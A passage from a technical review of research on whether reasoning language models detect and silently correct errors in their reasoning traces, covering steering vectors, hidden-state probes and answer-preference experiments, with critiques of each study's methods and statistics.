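| R1-14B | 77.4% | 0.5% | about 7% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 0.5% | about 9% |

For the R1 models, nearly every run with a planted error has a wrong trace, so the first and last columns are roughly comparable. For Qwen3-4B, the comparable figure after a planted error is about 35%, because many of its traces had already recovered. Natural errors are still much less likely to be followed by a right answer, but the gap is several times smaller than in the headline figures. There are also few natural recoveries, since 0.5% of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set is only about seven.

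The planted errors were also in arithmetic that the models could easily do, whereas natural errors tend to occur where a model struggles. A model that misread the question while writing its trace, for example, will probably misread it again in the reply. The low correction rate for natural errors is therefore consistent with an ability to correct easy sums. But it also means that high rates of silent correction in planted-error experiments are a poor guide to how often a wrong trace leads to a right answer in ordinary use.

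*GRACE* (2026) is a collection of traces with each step checked against a supplied text. In 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, the final answer was still right. This can happen without the model silently correcting a false step. An unfaithful step can be true, for example when the model uses a fact it remembers instead of the text, and in other cases a later step of the trace corrects the error.

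### Correcting the trace or solving the problem again

The models also silently corrected errors on the rewritten problems, such as the one about Carlos's oranges, so they were not just remembering GSM8K answers. Silent corrections were more common on these problems, rising from 20% to 49% for Qwen3-4B and from 55% to 69% for R1-8B. Phan and colleagues do not explain the increase, but the rewritten problems may have been easier.

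It is harder to rule out that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again. Besides hiding the question, Phan and colleagues tried starting the reply with "Based on my thinking above," to encourage the model to rely on its trace. In another version, they added "Wait" after the planted error. The table shows the share of GSM8K runs with a silent correction.

| Model | Standard test | Question hidden | Reply begins "Based on my thinking above," | "Wait" added |
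|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 21.8% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 31.5% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The drop after "Wait" is unsurprising, because the word prompts models to correct the error in the trace rather than silently. Phan and colleagues argue from the other two columns that the models do not simply ignore the trace. But the rates did fall, and on MATH500 requiring the opening reduced R1-32B's silent correction rate from 54% to 32%. This suggests that some of the original corrections depended on the model being free to start afresh.

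The remaining corrections could still have come from solving the problem again. In the egg example, after "Based on my thinking above," R1-32B listed the quantities again, added 3 and 4 to get 7, and arrived at 18. The opening phrase was inaccurate, because the model then redid the calculation. Hiding the question made little difference in this example, since the trace still contained the 3 and the 4.

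There is good evidence that replies normally depend on the reasoning trace. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. While writing a reply, the models attended considerably more to the trace than to the question. Some attention heads in the middle layers followed the trace in order, starting at its beginning and moving forward as the reply progressed.

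Zhang and colleagues also patched hidden states between traces with different answers. One question asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and its counterpart asked the same about a hexagon. Patching the number in the trace moved the model's preference by up to about half the distance between the two answers. This effect is substantial, but at halfway the model has roughly no preference, so the result falls short of the paper's claim that such changes "reliably alter the final answers".

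Both findings fit a simple account of silent correction, in which the model follows the trace's plan and copies its quantities but computes each sum again as it writes the reply. When it reaches "3 + 4 =", it only has to complete the sum, which even the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested could do every time. It could therefore replace the trace's 6 with 7 without detecting the error. But it could also copy the 6 instead of computing the sum, which would explain why some errors survive.

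One could test this account by having the model give a single number as soon as it closes the trace, with no room for working. If silent corrections depend on writing out the sum again, most of them should disappear. If they persist on problems with several steps, the model must have corrected the result internally.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the error internally, and that the direction used for steering, which they call the critique vector, represents this ability. They computed it by comparing an ordinary correct run with a silently corrected one for each of 1,000 questions from the GSM8K training set.

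They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each final answer and then averaged the differences over all the questions:

v = average of (h with silent correction − h in the ordinary run).

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The ordinary runs for two questions give (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the silently corrected runs give (2, 5) and (4, 3). The differences are (1, 3) and (1, 1), so their average, v, is (1, 2). Averaging removes what is particular to each question and keeps what the silently corrected runs have in common.

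To interpret the vector, they applied the step that normally converts the last hidden state into next-token scores, to see which words it would make more likely. In Qwen3-4B, the top words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". In R1-32B, they included "Wait", "however", "but", and Chinese expressions for "but actually" and "yet".

These words fit a direction for doubt, but the lists also contain an opening bracket and fragments such as "oque". The lists come from layer 29 in Qwen3-4B and layer 57 in R1-32B, whereas the steering experiments used layers 21 and 44. The words therefore describe vectors related to, but different from, the ones that produced the steering results.

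### What steering changes

Adding the vector made models better at correcting planted errors, as the GSM8K results for Qwen3-4B showed, and subtracting it made them worse. In the allowance problem, R1-32B had confirmed its wrong result of 70. With the vector added, it wrote that 5 × 8 is 40 and changed its answer to 60. In the lemonade problem, subtracting the vector stopped R1-32B from correcting the cost per gallon. Instead, it confirmed its wrong answer by working it out again as a fraction.

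The model made the allowance correction in words in its trace. The vector comes from silent corrections but also produces written ones, which suggests it represents something more general than a hidden ability.

Phan and colleagues also tested whether steering helps models find errors in solutions they did not produce. They used two human-labeled datasets: ProcessBench, which contains mathematics solutions, and BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues' set of puzzle traces. A model had to give the position of the first error or report that there was none.

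| Model | ProcessBench: vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | BIG-Bench Mistake: vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 78.7% | 81.2% | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.9% |
| R1-8B | 39.0% | 40.5% | 43.0% | 20.5% | 25.6% | 32.9% |
| R1-14B | 70.5% | 72.1% | 73.8% | 51.7% | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| R1-32B | 73.0% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 52.1% | 54.9% | 57.3% |

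All eight comparisons go in the expected direction, though most gains are only two or three points. As a control, Phan and colleagues steered with the hidden state that represents the word "wrong" at the model's input, and results rose or fell without a clear pattern. A random direction of the same size as the critique vector would have been a better control, especially for the subtractions, because a large enough change in any direction can damage a model's reasoning.

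Steering can also cause false corrections. Qwen3-4B became somewhat less accurate on solutions without errors, probably because it was more likely to reject correct steps. Phan and colleagues call the drop insignificant, but it could matter more in ordinary use, where most steps are correct and even a small rise in the false alarm rate would affect many of them.

Steering doesn't always make the model worse at judging correct solutions. In the problem about CDs, the unsteered Qwen3-4B reported an error that wasn't there, and the steered model accepted the solution.

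Stronger steering can help less. With a vector derived from MATH problems instead, R1-32B gained 5.2 points on the harder parts of ProcessBench at a strength of 0.4, but only 1.7 points at full strength. Subtracting this vector at full strength lowered the model's score by 20 points.

The evidence for a benefit is weak on problems without planted errors. Several scores did not change and two fell slightly, although Phan and colleagues report consistent gains across four sets of problems. R1-32B's gain on the 2024 AIME problems, from 63.3% to 66.7%, is one more right answer out of 30.

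The largest gain on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9% for Qwen3-4B, is hard to interpret because elsewhere in the same paper the unsteered model gets 96% of the unaltered GSM8K problems right. The two experiments used different sampling settings, but this is unlikely to explain a 38-point difference.

### A sign of correction or of corrupted text

The silently corrected runs differ from the ordinary runs in two ways: the model corrected an error, and there was a corrupted trace in its input. The critique vector could reflect either. If r, u and c are the average hidden states for corrected runs, uncorrected runs and clean runs, then

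v = r − c = (r − u) + (u − c).

The first part, r − u, separates successful from failed recovery when both traces are corrupted. The second part, u − c, reflects the corrupted text and its consequences, even when the model corrects nothing. Steering with v adds both parts.

Phan and colleagues ran two checks to test whether their probe detected the model's silent corrections or only the corrupted text. The probe had separated silently corrected runs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. In one check, they applied it to runs where the model had failed to recover. It classified 64% to 68% of these as corrected, compared with at least 98% of new corrected runs. They consider the rate for uncorrected runs close to the 50% expected from guessing and conclude that the probe responds to the correction.

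The probe separates clean runs from corrected ones so well that it should classify very few clean runs as corrected. That low rate, rather than chance, is the right baseline for the uncorrected runs. The probe classifies about two thirds of them as corrected, so corrupted text alone is often enough to trigger it. The gap between 68% and 98% suggests that it also detects something about recovery. When the question was hidden, the rate for uncorrected runs fell to 34% in R1-32B but stayed at 68% in Qwen3-4B, so how much the probe responds to each seems to vary by model and set-up.

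The second check used a new probe, trained to separate corrected from uncorrected runs. All of these runs had corrupted traces, so corrupted text alone can't explain the probe's AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH500.

But this probe used hidden states from the final answer, where the model had already written either the right numbers or the wrong ones. In the egg problem, a corrected answer has "3 + 4 = 7" where the trace has 6, while an uncorrected answer matches the trace. The probe could have learned to recognise that mismatch after the model had written the right sum, which would not show that an internal signal caused the correction.

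Hidden states from just before the model writes the sum would be much more informative. If a probe could predict from them whether the next number will be 6 or 7, the signal would at least come before the correction. Steering with r − u and u − c separately would also help. If u − c worked as well as the full vector, making the text seem suspicious would be enough to prompt a correction.

Changing the hidden states in this way can lead to corrections, but the steering results don't show that models use the same direction when they correct errors unaided. The wider evidence is also mixed. Yuan and colleagues found that four attempts to repair errors using a signal that predicts wrong traces all failed.

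## Internal signals of error and whether the model uses them

Researchers have to change a model's hidden states and observe the effect to learn whether the model uses the error information that a probe finds there. Two studies from 2026 found error signals inside small models, but acting on those signals helped little. In contrast, steering with the critique vector made models noticeably better at correcting planted errors.

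### Disagreement between layers

*Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) was an earlier attempt to find internal signs of faulty reasoning. Xie, Guo and colleagues gave Llama-2 and Mistral models true-or-false questions. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a provisional answer, the way a model normally converts its last hidden state into a word. Their measure, internal consistency, is the share of earlier layers whose provisional answer matches the final one.

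In one puzzle, jompuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are yumpuses, and no yumpus is amenable. The question is whether Polly, a jompus, is amenable. In one reasoning trace, Mistral-7B followed these rules and correctly answered "False", with an internal consistency of 0.875. In another, it made up the rule that jompuses are impuses, which are amenable, and answered "True", with an internal consistency of 0.656.

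Wrong traces were generally less consistent, so Xie and colleagues sampled 40 traces per question and gave the more consistent ones more weight in a vote. They report gains of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, which match a comparison with a single answer. The weighting added only 0.6 to 1.7 points over an ordinary vote among 40 step-by-step traces.

Writing out the reasoning made answers more accurate but also increased disagreement between the model's layers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the later layers fail to use some of the information computed in the middle layers. Part of the disagreement may come from converting the layers' internal states into answers, since on these puzzles the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the question.

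### A probe for wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues trained a probe to predict failure. They had Qwen2.5-3B write one trace for each of 100 MATH500 problems, took the hidden state at the last token, and labelled each trace by whether its final answer was wrong, without marking where the mistake was. They chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. They then did the same with eight other models and tested five of the nine probes on 200 new problems.

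| Model | Right answers | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| R1-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The headline AUROC of 0.95 therefore applies to only one model. The other four, including Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, have only cross-validation scores, which range from 0.76 to 0.98. The drop for the 1.5B model shows how much such scores can overstate a probe's performance when it has many more weights than training examples.

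The 72B model's score of 0.98 is also suspicious because the model got only 33% of the problems right, far fewer than the 3B model. The most likely reason for this low accuracy is a limit of 512 tokens per trace, which would cut off longer solutions before they reached an answer. A probe on the last token could then score well just by detecting whether the trace had finished.

In one wrong trace, Qwen2.5-3B had to find how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the trace an error score of 0.93. The model's stated confidence was generally only a little lower for wrong traces than for right ones, but it still distinguished them to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.67.

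Yuan and colleagues argue that the model conceals what it has detected. Their evidence is that a probe on the first step alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the word frequencies of that step, which is a weak baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on whole traces by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the trace backtracks. The probes scored 0.81 on both models, and the text classifier scored 0.78 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Qwen3-8B, so most of what the probes could predict was also predictable from the text.

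### Error or difficulty

A probe that predicts failure from the first step of a trace may be detecting that the problem is hard for the model. It is probably not detecting a mistake, because the first step usually doesn't contain one yet. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer factual questions correctly, using hidden states from before the models had written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also reports that probes can predict how hard people find a problem, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but that they predict the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64).

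To separate error from difficulty, Yuan and colleagues generated five traces for each of 50 problems and kept only the problems with both right and wrong answers, so difficulty is the same for the right and wrong traces. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Model | Problems kept | Average error score, right traces | Average error score, wrong traces | d |
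|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The paper's text reports effect sizes (d) from 0.55 to 0.83 and describes the differences as significant, but its table lists 0.13 for the 14B model and no value above 0.69. For R1-7B the effect was reversed (d = −0.30), although with 14 problems that could easily be chance.

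These effects are much smaller than an AUROC of 0.95 would suggest. If the scores of right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the 3B model's probe does most of its work by telling hard problems from easy ones. It also carries some information about the particular trace.

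However, difficulty can't fully explain every probe's results. Subhnil and colleagues continued Qwen3's traces many times from successive points to find where a right answer stopped being reachable. They then checked which wrong traces their probe, also trained on final answers, had passed as probably correct. For Qwen3-8B, the probe passed 47% of the wrong traces that a fresh continuation could still have saved, but 81% of those that a single step had ruined. It passed a similar share on problems that the model could hardly ever solve, where a difficulty detector would be expected to pass few.

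This probe may respond to signs of wavering, which would also explain why features of the text did nearly as well. Either way, it is poor at detecting a single step that ruins the reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes to locate that step, but no single probe did better than a rule that estimated its position from the length of the trace.

### Four failed repairs

Yuan and colleagues conclude from four failed repairs that the error signal has no causal role. Only some of these attempts test that.

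In the steering experiment, they took the direction ŵ given by the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, and changed each hidden state h to

h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ.

Here h · ŵ measures how far the state lies along the error direction. The formula removes that component at α = 1 and reverses it at larger values. At α = 2, for example, states at +2 and −2 swap positions. Strong settings therefore push some states towards error and others away from it, unlike the fixed push that Phan and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 60% to at most 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53% to at most 56% for Qwen2.5-3B, though the 3B model fell to 47% at α = 8.

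The researchers also generated several traces per problem and chose the one to which the probe gave the lowest error score. With twelve traces per problem from the 3B model, this method got 62% of answers right, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the twelve traces was right for 88% of the problems. The experiment doesn't change anything inside the model, so it can't establish causation. It shows that the probe is bad at telling right from wrong traces of the same problem, which again suggests that the probe is detecting how hard a problem is.

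Asking the model to revise its answer also involves no direct change to the hidden states. Revising every answer lowered both models' accuracy by 3 points. Asking for revision only when the answer was wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point, so better error detection would hardly have helped.

The last experiment patched hidden states from a correct reasoning trace into a new attempt at the same problem. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35% when the patch replaced the original states, and to 0% when it blended the two equally. Mixing states from two texts would probably disrupt a model whether or not it uses the error signal.

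In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 33% to 47% under a gentler change that subtracted only the error direction. The paper's text omits this result when it says that patching failed to improve accuracy. All the percentages for this model are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would mean that correct answers rose from five to seven. These results are too small and noisy to show that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", as the paper's title puts it.

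### Planted errors in arithmetic chains

Goel and colleagues planted errors in matched versions of the same problems, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising hard problems. Their probes detected the errors almost perfectly but could not predict which ones would reach the final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53.

One reason for the second result is that the researchers trained the probe to recognise corruption, not failure. If nearly every corrupted trace gets a high score, the remaining differences between scores may mean very little. The models were also weak at the task, solving only 23% to 31% of the clean problems in the four set-ups without reasoning mode. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 86 problems. An error counts as causing a failure only if the model solved the clean version, so each set-up had at most about 27 failures. With so few, each AUROC has a margin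 of error of at least 0.13 either way, though all five were near 0.5, which is some reassurance.

The comparison group also included problems that the model would have got wrong without any planted error. A cleaner test would use only problems that the model can solve.

Jia and Mu trained probes directly to predict whether a planted error would lead to a wrong answer. These did much better, with an AUROC of 0.78 on Gemma-2-9B, so hidden states can contain information about the outcome. Some of that information may again concern difficulty. Planted errors led to wrong answers far more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on GSM8K, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising the task type.

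Reasoning mode barely changed Qwen3-4B's detection score but cut its accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9% to 1.2%. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal persists when the answers get worse. But replies in reasoning mode averaged only about 90 tokens, so the model may have reached a length limit before it could finish.

### What a single layer can compute

Goel and colleagues found that most of the detection signal appeared after a single layer. When they used the hidden state of the last token, the AUROC rose from exactly 0.5 at layer 0, where a hidden state depends only on its own token, to about 0.9 after one layer. They attribute the jump to computation inside the model but do not identify what kind.

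Attention in the first layer can bring information about earlier words and digits to the last token, but it is unlikely to do much arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probes on Gemma 2 2B could decode the digits of both numbers in an addition from layer 5 of 26, with 88% to 100% accuracy. They could detect whether the model's answer was right only in much later layers, where accuracy passed 90%. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found the correct sum only in later layers.

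The early signal therefore more likely comes from a surface cue. Goel and colleagues' results support this, because averaging the layer-0 states of all the tokens already gave an AUROC of about 0.91. The model has processed nothing at layer 0, so this average reflects only which tokens the text contains. That conflicts with their explanation, which is that the average includes tokens that come after the model has processed the error.

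The tokens alone could reveal an error. For example, multiplying a result by 10 adds a digit. The templates also drew their numbers from fixed lists of prices, rates and percentages, so the correct results may often have been round numbers, and adding 1 would then leave an unusual last digit. The probe's success on types of error it had not seen in training doesn't rule this out, because all of those types can produce odd-looking numbers.

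A simple check would be to arrange the problems so that every number appears equally often as a right and as a wrong result. The average of the layer-0 states should then be useless for detecting errors, and any signal remaining in later layers would have to come from how the numbers relate to each other. Until someone does this, the "knowing" in the paper's title is doubtful. A surface cue would also explain why detection failed to predict the outcome, since an unusual number is in the text whether or not the model reacts to it.

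### Repairs triggered by the probe

When the probe flagged an error, Goel and colleagues also tried intervening: they told the model to recheck, had it redo the previous step, or sampled several versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest error score. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted traces.

| Repair | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
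| Telling the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Redoing the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Choosing among new next steps | 4 | 1 |

According to the abstract, telling the model to recheck broke about as many answers as it fixed, but in the table it changed none. Choosing among new steps fixed four answers and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B, which the paper presents as its safest result. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, all four would be improvements one time in 16. The researchers also did not compare the probe's choice with a random one, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiment the two did about equally well.

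Redoing the previous step stopped the probe from flagging an error in most traces, but accuracy improved little. Goel and colleagues infer that what the probe detects may not be the immediate cause of the wrong answers. Another possibility is that the models often replaced a planted error with one of their own that the probe did not recognise, since they failed most of the problems even without planted errors.

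Rechecking can work on easier problems. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used probes to decide which steps Gemma 2 2B should redo on GSM8K problems with only additions. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. However, a monitor outside the model used the error signal, so this is not evidence that the model itself uses it.

### Why steering helps in some experiments

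Two more steering experiments help explain why the critique vector worked so much better than Yuan and colleagues' error direction. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no reasoning training. They collected wrong answers that the models could recognise as wrong when asked separately, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City. When allowed to continue after giving these answers, the models took back at most 26% of them.

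Yang and Jia then computed the average difference in hidden states between true and false answers to unrelated questions, and applied it at the last token of the model's answer. Steering towards "false" made the models take back over 70% of all their answers, presumably including many of the right answers in the test set, while steering towards "true" made them take back almost none. When Llama-3.1-8B made a natural arithmetic error in a GSM8K solution, steering at the token where the error occurred led to the right answer in 20% of cases.

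Part of the effect of steering is that the model keeps writing. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after its answer 74% of the time without steering, but less than 1% of the time when steered towards "false". Adding "Wait" has a similar effect. But Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever stopped there even without steering, and steering still made it take back far more answers.

In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of direction within a single tiny model (3 million parameters) that they trained on a version of the CountDown number game. If the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, multiplying 6 by 75 makes the target unreachable unless the model backtracks, whereas multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, and subtracting 75 then gives 425. The researchers could therefore label exactly whether each step kept the target reachable.

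Probes predicted whether the model's final answer would be right, with an AUROC that reached about 0.94 by the end of the trace. But steering did not reliably improve the answers, whether the direction came from a probe, a difference between averages, or a vector trained to make right answers more likely. In the main comparison on 256 problems, the trained vector corrected five wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. The difference between averages corrected five and made four wrong, and a probe direction corrected three and made seven wrong.

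| Study | Source of the direction | Errors | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Average of silently corrected runs minus clean runs | Planted | Accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 77% to nearly 90% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Probe for wrong final answers | Natural | At most 4 points more in the main test |
| Jia and Mu | Probe for the effect of a planted error | Planted | No better than random directions |
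| Yang and Jia | Average of true answers minus false ones | Natural | 20% of GSM8K mistakes led to right answers |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Three methods | Natural | No consistent gain |

The kind of error explains part of the disagreement. Phan and colleagues planted errors in easy sums, where extra checking was likely to succeed, and the critique vector helped little on problems without planted errors. So the two sides got similar results on natural errors.

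But Jia and Mu also inserted the errors they studied, and steering along their probe's direction had no effect. Steering along a combination of eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the error had led to a wrong answer. That was the best result from 66 settings, so the true rate is probably lower.

The method used to find the direction may also matter, because a probe's weights don't necessarily point along the change that an error makes. Suppose an error adds 1 to feature A, which also contains an unrelated quantity n, and feature B contains only n. The best detector computes A − B, which cancels n, so its weights are (1, −1). But the average difference between activations with and without the error is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would also change B, which the error doesn't affect.

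A direction that a probe can easily read may still have no visible effect on behaviour. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) pushed a Qwen model's hidden states along a direction for difficulty. This changed the probe's readings in later layers, but the model's reasoning stayed the same length.

The method can't be the whole explanation either, since differences between averages failed in Nwadike and colleagues' model. The direction's effect on the model's behavior seems to matter most. A single direction can't supply the right answer, because answers differ between problems, but it can make the model express doubt about what it has written and check it. The words associated with the critique vector suggest doubt, and Yang and Jia's direction produces it on demand. Steering should then help when the direction can trigger an existing habit of checking and the model can do the step correctly.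 Phan and colleagues' experiments met both conditions. The Qwen2.5 models that Yuan and colleagues steered had no reasoning training and were working on problems they often failed.

The ChainSearch result fits less well, because that model had learned to backtrack and steering changed how often it backtracked. But most of its mistakes were bad choices in a search, and backtracking doesn't show which choice is better.

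### An experiment that would decide

The comparison needs one reasoning model, such as Qwen3-4B, and one set of problems. Researchers would collect traces with planted errors and traces with natural errors at steps that the model usually gets right. For each kind of error, they would compute one direction from a probe and another from the difference between averages, comparing right and wrong traces of the same problem to control for difficulty. They would then add each direction at the same layer and strength, and count how many answers it corrects and how many it makes wrong. A random direction and one computed from the effect of adding "Wait" would serve as controls.

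If both methods worked on planted errors and neither worked on natural ones, the kind of error would explain the dispute. If only the difference between averages worked, and it worked on both kinds of error, the problem would be the probe directions. If the "Wait" direction worked just as well, the critique vector would cause doubt in general rather than signal an error.

Even if steering with a direction succeeds, that would not show that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering. To test that, the researchers would have to remove the direction, using Yuan and colleagues' formula with α = 1, while the model continues from a planted error. If the model then made far fewer corrections but solved problems without planted errors as well as before, its corrections would depend on that direction. Phan and colleagues' subtraction experiment is similar, but it subtracts a fixed amount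 from every state, which may harm the model's reasoning in other ways. If removal had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might hold the same information in another direction.

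## Earlier and later answers within one line of reasoning

A model may give one answer to a question immediately, another halfway through its reasoning trace and a third at the end. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) found that models often return to a wrong first answer after reasoning, but that a model choosing between two of its own answers nearly always picks the later one.

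### First answers that come back

Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-Next-80B to answer each question immediately, then again after full reasoning. They used MMLU-Pro, MuSR (puzzles about short stories) and DetectBench (questions that depend on implicit clues). The last column, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how much reasoning improved the score.

| Model | Test | Immediate answers that were wrong | Share of those that returned after reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
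|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52% | 26% | 24 points |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench | 44% | 36% | 12 points |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR | 42% | 62% | 2 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41% | 32% | 18 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39% | 35% | not reported |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 38% | 59% | 4 points |

Wrong immediate answers reappeared as final answers most often on MuSR, where reasoning hardly helped. This is partly arithmetic, because an error that reasoning corrects can't reappear. The share of wrong final answers that match the immediate answer is more informative. On MMLU-Pro, about 48 of Qwen3-8B's 100 wrong final answers repeated its immediate answer. These questions have up to ten options, so random wrong guesses would match the immediate answer only about one time in nine.

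The overlap doesn't show that the first answer influenced the reasoning. Shen and Yao do not say whether the model could see its immediate answer while it reasoned. If it couldn't, the two attempts went wrong in the same way without one affecting the other. Full reasoning runs also share errors. When Shen and Yao sampled 20 answers per question and the majority was wrong, the wrong answers often all agreed. We would still need to know how often a second full run repeats the first one's error. If that rate is similar to the overlap with the immediate answer, the immediate answer has no special influence on the model.

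Models often have an answer ready before they reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. But on one of the tests, inserting incorrect reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. So even when a model can reach an answer without reasoning, it may change that answer after reasoning.

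### Choosing between two answers

In their second experiment, Shen and Yao took two answers from Qwen3-8B, one at a turning point in its reasoning where it was already confident and one after it had finished reasoning. The two answers differed on 43 of 200 MuSR questions and 61 of 350 MMLU-Pro questions. The model then had to choose between them. Shen and Yao removed the labels and balanced the order so that neither could reveal which answer came later. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

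| | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the final answer | 42 of 43 (97.7%) | 58 of 61 (95.1%) |
| Chose the intermediate answer when only that was right | 0 of 18 (0%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Chose the final answer when only that was right | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 25 of 26 (96.2%) |

Asking the model to choose between its intermediate and final answers did not improve accuracy. When exactly one of the answers was correct, the model chose it in 15 of 34 cases on MuSR and 26 of 41 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 16 and 26 for always taking the final answer. Its average confidence in its wrong choices rounded to 100%. The samples are small, so the true rate of choosing a correct intermediate answer could be as high as 18% on MuSR and 30% on MMLU-Pro.

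These results are compatible with the persistence of first answers. A first answer persists when the model never changes it, while the preference for later answers applies only once the answer has changed. If a model's immediate answer to the egg problem is 20 and its reasoning also ends in 20, the error has persisted and the model has no second answer to choose from. If the model instead has 18 halfway through, ends with 20 and then picks 20, it has preferred the later answer. In both cases it gives the answer its full reasoning ended with.

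### Length, completeness or solving again

Shen and Yao call this a "longer-reasoning preference bias", meaning that the model favors an answer because more reasoning led to it. That is possible only if the model was given the reasoning, but Shen and Yao do not print the prompt or say whether Qwen3-8B was given the traces or just the two answers. With just the answers, it would have had no way to tell which came later. It could only have solved the question again, and would presumably have tended to pick the answer that matched its own completed solution.

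Another of their results partly tests whether the model chooses between candidate answers by solving the question again. A vote among three fresh attempts by Qwen3-8B got 22 of the 43 disputed MuSR questions right. The model got only 15 right when choosing between the candidates, so it was probably doing something other than solving the question again. However, the vote could also return a third answer, and neither candidate was right on 9 of the questions, which could account for the whole difference.

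Better evidence shows that the traces matter when a model can see them. Shen and Yao gave the complete traces to DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, whose majority vote picked the final answer in 93% of the MuSR disputes and 92% of those on MMLU-Pro. When Qwen3-8B first condensed both traces into summaries of roughly equal length, the figures fell to 70% and 62%.

Summaries made the reviewers less likely to choose the final answer, but no better at recognising the right one. With full traces on MMLU-Pro, they chose the final answer in 100% of cases where only that answer was right and 73% of cases where only the intermediate answer was right, a gap of 27 points. With summaries, the figures were 69% and 43%, a gap of 26 points. On MuSR, the gap was close to zero with both full traces and summaries.

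The preference may also depend less on length than on completeness. In one example, about a car coasting uphill, the intermediate trace breaks off at the question of whether to split the acceleration into components, and the answer "E" follows, which a reviewer has good reason to distrust. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured preferences for length and for completeness in five models. When one response was merely padded, Llama-3.3-70B strongly favoured the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. When one response was cut short, all five models preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

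A more basic problem is that in four of the examples, the intermediate and final traces differ from the opening sentences, so one cannot be a continuation of the other. The intermediate answers apparently came from separate runs that stopped early. If so, the experiment compares a short attempt with a full one rather than two points in the same trace, and some of the disagreements are ordinary variation between attempts.

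### Reasoning past a right answer

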